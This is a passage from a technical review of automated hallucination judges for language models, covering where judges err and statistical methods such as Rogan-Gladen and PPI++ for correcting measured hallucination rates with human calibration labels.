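The 22 overturned labels are about 9% of QAGS-C. If the other contested labels in SummEval were overturned at the same rate, about 12% of its labels would be wrong. Most of the corrections relabeled a "consistent" summary as a hallucination, which suggests that the original annotators erred mainly by overlooking hallucinations. The corrections also raised the models' measured accuracy. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, which eliminated about two thirds of its apparent mistakes.

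The review was biased toward the models, though. The reviewers saw detailed reasons from both models but only labels from the original annotators. Both reviewers were authors of the study and used their own definitions of hallucination. They initially disagreed with each other on 12% of the QAGS-C cases and 17% of the SummEval cases. If discussion didn't settle a case, it went to a majority vote in which the models had two of the five votes. The study shows that many of the old labels are doubtful, but the share it overturned is probably too high.

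Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test on ExpertQA, an older set of expert-labeled answers. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels they sampled. After setting aside 14 sentences that contained nothing to verify, they gave 30 of the rest to experts, who saw neither the original label nor the model's verdict. The experts sided with the model on 28. One of the original labels had marked as correct the statement that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, although many such databases can. (The experts could use search engines and language models, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of AI.)

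The result was different for SciFact, a set of scientific claims that comes with the evidence behind each label. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the recorded evidence didn't justify the label. Experts could decide only 10 of the other 17, and they preferred the original label in 6 of those. Recorded evidence makes it much easier to defend a label and possible to tell when the label is wrong.

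### Dividing the work

People and models make different mistakes, so dividing the work sensibly between them can beat using either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They compared all verdicts, from people and models, with labels from a separate group of high-quality human raters, which they treated as the correct answers.

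Their model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. The model was right on 87.7% of sentences. Crowd workers, recruited for general competence rather than skill at checking facts, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

But people did better on the sentences where the model's confidence was lowest. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowd's majority vote. Giving people just these sentences, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This requires a confidence score that tracks accuracy, so it would not have worked with EAVer, whose confidence ratings were a poor guide to its accuracy.

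Showing the crowd workers only the search results and quotations the model had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. When they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. As the workers got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

In the audits, by contrast, experts saw the model's whole argument and improved. But these experts knew their subject and had recorded their own verdicts before they saw the model's. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that making people decide first reduces over-reliance, so it seems wise to have anyone who reviews a judge decide first too.

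Which of the two should do most of the checking depends on the claim:

- **Claims with a known answer**, such as whether a software package exists, can go almost entirely to a model. People need to check only a sample of its verdicts.
- **Ordinary claims that a web search can settle** should go to a model first. People should take the ones it is unsure about, and see its evidence but not its verdict.
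- **Claims about specialist research** need both. An expert working alone misses too much, and a model can win an argument it should lose, so the expert should judge first and then audit the disputes. Auditing three quarters of the disputes took Huang and colleagues to 89.5%, almost as high as auditing all of them.
- **Claims that turn on a definition**, such as how loosely a paraphrase may follow its source, need a person to set the rule before anyone applies it.

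For the first three kinds, people should also check some claims that nobody disputes. In the first audit, the procedure could not find the 16 hidden claims that both the expert and the model got wrong, because they produced no disagreement.

The models in these studies date mostly from 2025. Newer models are probably unsure about fewer claims, and crowd workers and doctoral students have presumably not improved as much, so people would have less to add when checking ordinary facts.

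## Where do automated judges go wrong?

Automated judges make mistakes for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Accepting plausible falsehoods

A judge that can't search can rely only on its memory, and false claims written by language models usually sound true. Zheng and colleagues, who built the small checker EAVer, measured the false support rates of several judges, or the share of unsupported claims that each one accepted.

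| Judge | Search | Machine-labeled set | Human-labeled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE, using GPT-4.1 | Yes | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore, using GPT-4.1 | Yes | 55% | 50% |

The 69% figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably too high. VeriScore supplied the labels in the first set, and because it uses only snippets, some of the claims it marked unsupported must be true. A judge that correctly accepts those claims from memory is counted as wrong. That would explain why the two Claude models do so much better on the human labels while Qwen3-8B, which stores far fewer facts, does not. The two sets also contain different claims, so other explanations are possible. Even 42% is a lot. If 200 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a judge with that rate would accept 84 of them.

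Judges that can search still accept unsupported claims. On the human-labeled set, SAFE, which uses search, accepted them at a slightly higher rate than GPT-4.1 did without search, although the two rates cover somewhat different claims.

Part of the cause seems to be that models generally tend to say yes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open models whether simple statements were true. In just over half of their comparisons between two models, the rates at which the two accepted false statements added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them accepted most of the false statements it saw.

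Training a judge to look for counter-evidence works better than just giving it a search tool. EAVer's training cut Qwen3-8B's false support rate, the share of unsupported claims it accepts, from about 90% to roughly 40%. Zheng and colleagues then collected cases in which the model had found enough evidence but still gave the wrong verdict, corrected only the verdict, and trained the model to prefer the corrected version. About half of the 794 corrections went in each direction, so the model couldn't improve just by rejecting more claims. In a version of EAVer built on Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the false support rate on the machine-labeled set from 38.5% to 34.2% without reducing overall accuracy.

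### Thin evidence

A judge with search can still go wrong if the results don't contain the relevant evidence. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a physics review for the claim that leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, can contribute to a rare decay. SAFE found snippets showing that the review was about leptoquarks, but none that mentioned the decay, so it rejected the claim. Fan and colleagues' judge opened the review, found a discussion of the decay and accepted the claim.

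Snippets can also make a false claim look true. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot's claim that dizziness on standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. A clinician marked this as an error because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis, a drop in blood pressure on standing, and some patients who have it feel nothing. When GPT-5.4 received passages from a medical library, it quoted the definition and refuted the claim. When it received Google snippets, it accepted the claim, partly because a hospital's website had put "orthostatic hypotension" in parentheses after "Feeling dizzy when standing up". The results also included a standard medical reference, but its snippet broke off in the middle of the definition.

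The obvious remedy is to have the judge read whole documents. Fan and colleagues looked at the cases where their judge was right about a source's content and SAFE was wrong. They attributed half of these to SAFE's lack of context and the rest to differences in strictness. Their judge took about as long as an OpenAI model that searches the web freely, but cost about a third as much.

Full text would have settled the leptoquark claim but might not have settled the dizziness claim, because the hospital's website used the term loosely. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) conclude that methods that look up evidence are extremely sensitive to the quality of their sources.

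Even a judge that opens documents can fail to find the evidence it needs. A model cited a real 2003 ruling by a US appeals court, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and gave the volume and page where it was published. The judge found the ruling online but no web page that confirmed the volume and page numbers, so it rejected the reference. A human reviewer confirmed that the citation was right. Fan and colleagues found that insufficient search results were the most common reason their judge was wrong about whether a legal reference existed.

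A judge's verdicts also depend on its rules for missing evidence. That legal judge is told to count a citation as hallucinated if it is too ambiguous to trace, but not if the website blocks access or fails to load. Both rules are defensible, but the second makes the judge more likely to miss an invented detail when the cited source is behind a paywall.

### Expert subjects

The medical study by Huang, Dai and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University is a much harder test than most because clinicians, rather than test designers, decided what counted as an error. It uses MedExpert, a collection of 540 questions about mental health and prenatal care with chatbots' answers. Clinicians had flagged 225 sentences in these answers as factually wrong. Five clinicians then rechecked those sentences, kept only 86 as errors and reclassified the other 139, in many cases because the sentence was accurate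 but incomplete.

The automated check worked as follows:

1. A program split each sentence into claims.
2. A search tool retrieved ten passages for each claim from a library of 30.3 million, drawn from research abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work.
3. A judge labeled the claim supported, refuted, ambiguous (if the passages conflicted) or without evidence.
4. The program flagged the sentence if any of its claims had a label that counted as an error.

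With the best of four search tools, GPT-5.4 refuted a claim in only 25.6% of the 86 wrong sentences. When ambiguous claims and claims without evidence also counted as errors, this rose to 55.8%, but false alarms tripled. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Labels counted as errors | Errors caught, of 86 | False alarms, of 139 | Share of sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
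| Refuted | 22 | 17 | 17% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 36 | 41 | 34% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 48 | 54 | 45% |

These false alarm rates may be unusually high, because a clinician had originally objected to all of the 139 sentences. But the full collection has about 10,000 sentences that no clinician flagged, so even a low rate produces many false alarms. The published scores imply that the strictest rule catches 38 of the flagged errors in the full collection and raises about 640 false alarms, while the broadest rule catches about 100 and raises about 3,200.

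Of the 48 wrong sentences in the last row of the table, the judge flagged 10, but for reasons that didn't match the clinicians'. It found support for every claim in the other 38.

Huang, Dai and colleagues then tried to improve the result, using the strictest rule:

- **Other models.** A small model from 2025, Mistral Small 3, caught the most errors, at 34.9%. Its successor, which is about five times as large, caught 19.8%. Extra medical training doubled the share caught by Google's Gemma 3, but only from 8.1% to 16.3%.
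- **More reasoning.** GPT-5.4 caught 25.6% at both low and high effort, although it used eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort. The extra reasoning mostly made it hedge.
- **Wider sources.** Replacing the medical library with Google results lowered the share caught to 17.4%. Google Scholar gave 15.1%, and so did the two combined.

Most of these differences could be due to chance, because there were only 86 errors. The true figure for GPT-5.4 could be anywhere from about 18% to 36%, and its gap with Mistral Small 3 isn't statistically significant. But it's fairly clear that none of the changes produced a large improvement.

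To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, grade the passages and the judges' reasoning. Most of the problems were in the passages. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search tool were readable, came from a reliable source, matched the claim's subject and patient group, and clearly confirmed or contradicted the claim. For example, a judge may have to check a claim about the adult dose of ibuprofen against a passage that gives the dose per kilogram of body weight.

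The judges' most common reasoning errors were drawing conclusions that went beyond the evidence, ignoring relevant passages, and sounding more certain than the evidence justified. GPT-5.4 made no such errors in 89% of its verdicts, compared with 64% for Mistral Small 3. These grades are less reliable than those for the passages, because people agreed only moderately with Claude about the reasoning (kappa of 0.57).

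If GPT-5.4 usually reasoned correctly but missed three quarters of the errors, better evidence should help more than a better judge. Results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with known evidence, fit this. The library contains 90% of the papers behind those claims, and GPT-5.4 refuted 81% of the false claims.

Huang, Dai and colleagues call the failures fundamental limitations of retrieving evidence and then judging it, which seems too strong. They ran only one search per claim, which returned ten short passages, and did not test a judge that plans several searches and reads whole papers. They also used GPT-5.4, which is older than OpenAI's current models. Some of the clinicians' objections are about wording that another clinician might accept. For now, the paper's most practical suggestion is to send uncertain claims to a medical expert when an error could do harm.

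### Recent events

A judge can mistake a true statement for an invention if it concerns something that happened after the judge's training data ends. GPT-5-mini, which gives most of the verdicts in HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues, has a training cutoff of May 2024. Han Kang won the Nobel Prize in Literature that October, so GPT-5-mini might well reject this claim if it had to judge from memory. GPT-5.2, one of the models it judges, has a cutoff of August 2025, so its training data covers 15 more months of events than the judge's.

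Fan and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using research papers from 2023 or earlier and medical guidelines from before 2023, and by having the judge search. Someone testing a chatbot on current affairs can't do this.

The risk of relying on outdated facts is greatest when a judge searches only for claims on which it has low confidence. If its training data names a company's former chief executive, the judge may accept that name with high confidence and skip the search that would show the company has a new one. EAVer and FaStfact both skip the search for claims on which they have high confidence.

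Even a judge that finds the new information may not rely on it. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) had models answer questions from documents. GPT-5-mini's answers were faithful to the document for 94% of questions about finance and all of those on general topics, but for only 72% when the document contradicted common knowledge. Those documents were deliberately false, so ignoring them was partly sensible. But a model can't easily distinguish such a falsehood from a surprising truth that postdates its training.

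It is unclear how often judges make this mistake in practice. Evaluators can easily guard against it by giving the judge today's date, showing it the date of each source, and requiring a search for any claim about a current position, price, record or law. But dates aren't always available. The medical library was published in 2024 and doesn't record when its passages were written, so Huang, Dai and colleagues couldn't test whether outdated evidence had caused any of the errors.

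### When judges make the same mistakes

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Their errors were correlated, especially when the models shared a developer or architecture, or were individually accurate. Better models are therefore less useful for checking each other than their accuracy alone would suggest.

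Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of false claims that two judges both accept. If p₁ and p₂ are the judges' false support rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 9% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 16.6%. Replacing the second judge with one whose errors have a correlation of only 0.26 with the first judge's lowers this to 14.5%. Replacing it instead with one that accepts only 15% of false claims lowers it to 10.4%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

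Gorbett and colleagues found the same thing when they used probes as judges. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. So when an evaluator adds a second judge, its accuracy matters more than which company made it.

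Larger panels have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Mixing different kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge on grading tasks, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since the human graders also disagreed with each other.

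Asking models about opposites can reveal errors they share without the need for human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and if two models both do this, they share an error. When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It can't expose the rest because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

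In these tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, so agreement between two judges doesn't prove that a claim is true. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary answers, because half of the claims in the test pairs are false by design.

### Favoring their own family

A judge might also be more lenient toward models from its own family. This is hard to measure, because those models may get high marks for writing good answers.

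*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Each judge chose the better of two answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from that family's judge with the average from the other three. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points, and Yi's bias was the same size. A simpler comparison, between how a judge treats its own family and how it treats the others, showed a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. It was misleading because it mixed bias with answer quality, and Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

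Familiarity may partly explain the effect. Text from the judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

Other results are mixed:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Two weaker Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used leading models as judges and found no strong sign that they favored their own families.
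- Sharma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to detect hallucinations and had two people check 150 of its verdicts. It was about equally reliable on its own answers and on GPT-5-nano's.

Only the last of these concerns hallucinations, and it is too small to settle the question. Even if the 150 examples were split evenly between the two models, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily go unnoticed, and all the biases that Awuni and colleagues found were smaller than that. Judges may still show less favoritism in fact-checking, because deciding whether a document contains a date depends less on taste than choosing the better of two essays.

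The usual remedy is a panel with judges from several companies, like the one Google DeepMind uses.

### Contested and changing facts

Some claims have no clear verdict. HealthVer is a collection of health claims, mostly about COVID-19, taken from search results. People compared the claims with statements from scientific articles. Huang, Dai and colleagues sorted its 1,851 claims by the evidence found: 606 had support, 339 had evidence against them, 429 had neither, and 477 had both, so more than a quarter were contested.

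A judge with only two labels has to mark each of those 477 claims "true" or "false". According to earlier work cited by Huang, Dai and colleagues, such judges tend to answer "true" only when they find exact support and "false" for various other reasons. A "false" label can therefore mean that a claim is wrong, disputed or merely obscure.

Adding labels separates these cases, but someone still has to decide how to count them. If a chatbot had made all 1,851 claims, its hallucination rate could be any of the following:

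| What counts as a hallucination | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only refuted claims | 339 ÷ 1,851 | 18% |
| Refuted claims, leaving out the unresolved ones | 339 ÷ 945 | 36% |
| Refuted claims and those without evidence | 768 ÷ 1,851 | 41% |
| Every claim without clear support | 1,245 ÷ 1,851 | 67% |

Counting every claim without clear support as a hallucination also makes the hallucination rate depend heavily on the search tool. When GPT-5.4 judged the same medical claims using passages from two search tools, it refuted 5.0% of them with the first tool and 7.1% with the second. But the first tool left many more claims without evidence, so the share without clear support was 35.0% with the first and 21.7% with the second. An evaluator who counted all of these claims could lower a chatbot's measured hallucination rate by 13 points just by switching from the first tool to the second.

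It is therefore best to publish the share for each label. The refuted share and the share without clear support give readers a low and a high figure. A wide gap between them is a sign that the evidence is too thin or too divided for a single rate.

A judge given extra labels can label a claim "ambiguous" instead of making a difficult decision. Requiring it to quote at least one passage for the claim and one against it would make that harder.

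Automated judges can mistake a change in the facts for a disagreement about them. For example, a chatbot may recommend a treatment that is right under last year's guideline but wrong under this year's. A judge that finds both guidelines could call the claim ambiguous, even though experts no longer disagree. If the claim and both guidelines are dated, the judge can give a definite verdict without needing another label.

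## How do you get a sound rate from an imperfect judge?

A judge's mistakes affect the rate it reports, so two judges can report very different rates for the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two judges on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers based on Reddit posts. MiniCheck, the small trained checker, found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while a large language model found 11.0%. Both judges rejected the same 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. The true rate can't be determined from these numbers alone because they don't show how often each judge was wrong. An evaluator can have people label some of the claims, use those labels to estimate each judge's error rates, and then correct the reported rate.

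### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let θ (theta) be the true share of a model's claims that are correct. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct claims, which is its sensitivity, and rejects a share q₀ of the false ones, which is its specificity. The claims it accepts therefore include θ·q₁ that are correct and (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) that are false. The total share it accepts is:

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

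Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

Suppose Model A's true hallucination rate is 20%, and the judge has q₁ = 0.97 and q₀ = 0.50. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge accepts 776 of the 800 correct ones and 100 of the 200 false ones. It rejects the other 124, so the measured hallucination rate is 12.4%. The correction gives θ = (0.876 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.376 ÷ 0.47 = 0.80. This means 80% of the claims are correct, which matches the true hallucination rate of 20%.

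As with FActScore's judges, the direction of the error depends on the model being tested. This judge's rate is too low for models that hallucinate in more than 5.7% of their claims and too high for those that hallucinate in fewer.

### When one model's falsehoods are harder to spot

Suppose Model B hallucinates more, in 25% of its claims, but its false claims are more plausible, so the judge rejects only 30% of them. If the judge accepts 97% of the true claims, it accepts 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 90.25% of all Model B's claims and reports a hallucination rate of 9.75%.

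| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 25% |
| Specificity (q₀) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rate the judge reports | 12.4% | 9.75% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 20% | 25% |
| Corrected with Model A's error rates | 20% | 14.4% |

The judge makes Model B look better than Model A, although Model B is worse. Correcting each model's reported rate with the judge's error rates on that model restores the right order. Using the judge's error rates on Model A for both models is worse than no correction, because it increases Model B's false lead from 2.65 points to 5.6. This happens because the correction divides any difference between the reported rates by 0.47, whether the difference comes from the models or from the judge.

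### Youden's J and the margin of error

The divisor, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts false claims as often as correct ones. Here it is 0.47 for Model A and 0.27 for Model B. A lower J also makes the correction magnify random errors more.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this uncertainty. If the judge checks n claims, and the calibration set (which both people and the judge have labeled) has m₁ correct claims and m₀ false ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about:

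[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ J²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples. Running the judge on more claims shrinks only the first term, while the other two depend on the number of human labels.

In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as it should.

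A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose the judge checks 5,000 of Model A's claims, and people label another 500, of which 400 are correct and 100 false. The corrected rate has a margin of 5.4 percentage points in either direction. Using only the 500 human labels would give a margin of 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 85%, and for a hallucination rate of 20% they have to be about 89%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

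### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by starting from the human labels and using the judge only to adjust them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced an improved version, which works as follows for a hallucination rate:

1. People label a random sample of the model's claims, and the evaluator calculates the hallucination rate in the sample.
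2. The judge checks the sample and a much larger set of the same model's claims.
3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's rate on the sample from its rate on the large set. This estimates whether the sample happened to contain unusually many or few hallucinations.
4. The evaluator multiplies the difference by a weight, λ (lambda), and adds it to the human rate.

Suppose people find 110 hallucinations in the 500 claims from Model A (22%). The judge rejects 67 of those 500 (13.4%) but only 12.4% of the 5,000 claims, so the sample probably contained slightly too many hallucinations. With λ at 0.63, the estimate is 22 + 0.63 × (12.4 − 13.4), or about 21.4%.

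This works even with a bad judge. If the sample is random, the judge's rates on the sample and the large set are equal on average, so its mistakes cancel out in the subtraction. A bad judge only makes the adjustment less useful. The original method always set λ to 1, which could make the result less precise than the human labels alone. PPI++ estimates the best λ from the data and moves it toward 0 if the judge is uninformative. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), PPI++ is never worse than human labels alone in large samples, and is better if the judge's verdicts carry any information.

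For Model A, the best λ is about 0.63, which gives a margin of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 from human labels alone. Reaching the same margin without the judge would take about 210 more human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the original method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as calibration labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. Each 10% sample had only 41 to 49 votes, but an ordinary interval from that many votes alone would be narrower than either, at about 23 to 26 points. PPI++ did better than Rogan-Gladen mainly because the judges were very weak and it gave them little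 weight.

PPI++ needs a random sample of labeled claims from the model being tested, and a new sample for each new model. Rogan-Gladen uses labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so its calibration set can have a different share of false claims and can even come from another model. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when the share of false claims differed between the calibration and test sets, while prediction-powered inference became biased. This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both sets, which it didn't for Models A and B.

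### The danger of sharing a calibration set

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when two real models share a calibration set. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the calibration set.

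In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the difference each method estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
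| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, mainly because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. With the other judge, the shared correction also had the wrong sign, at −21.8 points.

PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overestimated its size, and its interval missed the true value. With so weak a judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration labels, so the error may have occurred because the third of the questions used for calibration was unrepresentative.

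Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set. Sharing can still be unsafe if the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points. Using PPI++ with a shared calibration set doesn't help either. Fiedler shows that its formula becomes identical to Rogan-Gladen when λ is chosen to remove the bias.

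A judge's error rates can also differ between prompts to the same models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then followed up with different prompts. The scorer that looked for unsupported claims had an overall F1 of 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. Measured with this scorer, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. Measured on the same answers with a second model, used as the reference, the increase was only 2.3 points. No people labeled the answers, and the false alarm rates came from so few answers that chance could explain the range.

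### Drawing the calibration sample

The safest calibration set is a random sample of the claims the rate is supposed to cover, labeled by people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. Each model needs its own sample. Each subject also needs one if the evaluator reports a rate for it, because *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) notes that pooled error rates mostly reflect whichever datasets supply the most claims.

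Labeling the difficult claims instead reveals more of the judge's mistakes, but it makes the judge look less accurate than it is. With one of Crayton's prompts, the scorer was correct on 63% of the answers it flagged in a sample of hard cases, and 97% in a balanced sample.

An evaluator can include extra cases that are difficult and then weight the results to correct for the imbalance. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had experts check 100 of 300 claims to estimate how many errors an automated checker had missed. The sample included all 11 claims that judges had disputed, so disputed claims made up 11% of the sample but only 3.7% of the full set. The study weighted each group by its share of the full set, because pooling the claims without weights would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

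### How many labels are needed

The number of labels depends on the margin of error the evaluator can accept. For Model A, assuming independent claims and 5,000 claims checked by the judge, a margin of 3 points in either direction requires about:

- 680 labels without the judge;
- 480 labels with PPI++;
- 2,440 labels with Rogan-Gladen, if the calibration set is a random sample.

The last number is so high because only a fifth of the labeled claims are false, and specificity has to be estimated from those. Lee and colleagues show how to need fewer labels by choosing the right mix of correct and false claims. But nobody knows which claims are false before labeling them, so this mainly helps evaluators who already have a labeled collection.

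In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but this isn't a good general rule. Their judge accepts 30% of all answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, so the corrected accuracy is exactly zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same judge accepted 70% of all answers, an interval that narrow would require about 540 labels by their variance formula, even with unlimited test items.

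Comparing two models takes more labels than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between Models A and B, an evaluator needs about 870 labels per model with PPI++, or 1,090 without the judge.

Sharing a calibration set between models saves less labeling than it seems to, because the evaluator first has to check that the judge's error rates are the same for each model. Detecting a difference between a specificity of 0.50 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B takes about 90 false claims from each. To find that many in random samples, the evaluator has to label about 450 of Model A's claims and 360 of Model B's, which is nearly enough for a separate PPI++ estimate for each model. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false alarm rates requires about 292 answers without unsupported claims for each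 prompt.

### Claims from the same answer

These calculations assume that claims are independent, but claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage. On one reading test, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation accounted for the grouping.

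A rule of thumb from survey research shows the effect on claims. If people label k claims from each answer, and r is the correlation between the verdicts on two claims from the same answer, then:

effective number of claims = number labeled ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, 500 claims taken five at a time from 100 answers are worth about 280 independent ones. Taken 25 at a time from 20 answers, they are worth only 86. It is therefore better to label a few claims from many answers, although each new answer means reading up on a new topic. (If the rate is a share of all claims, longer answers also have to count for more.)

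The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate the interval. A program draws whole answers at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original sample. It then recalculates the corrected rate, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. The program also has to redraw the calibration set each time, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

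*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of points. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study resampled whole papers 10,000 times, varied the two error rates each time, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction.

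If two models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each prompt before averaging. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so this usually gives a narrower confidence interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for calculating grouped and paired intervals.

### What to report

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless you know which judge produced it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) used several judges to measure the rate of unsupported citations in the same outputs. The rate was about 3% with the most lenient judge and 14% to 18% with a strict one, largely because the strict judge wrongly rejected more supported citations.

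Fiedler's checklist for reports includes the correction method, the design and size of the calibration set, the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, and what the confidence interval covers. For Model A, a report could read:

"Model A hallucinated in 21% of claims (95% interval: 17% to 25%). We used PPI++ with 5,000 claims checked by the judge and 500 labeled by people, five per answer. In the labeled sample, the judge accepted 97% of correct claims and 50% of false ones."

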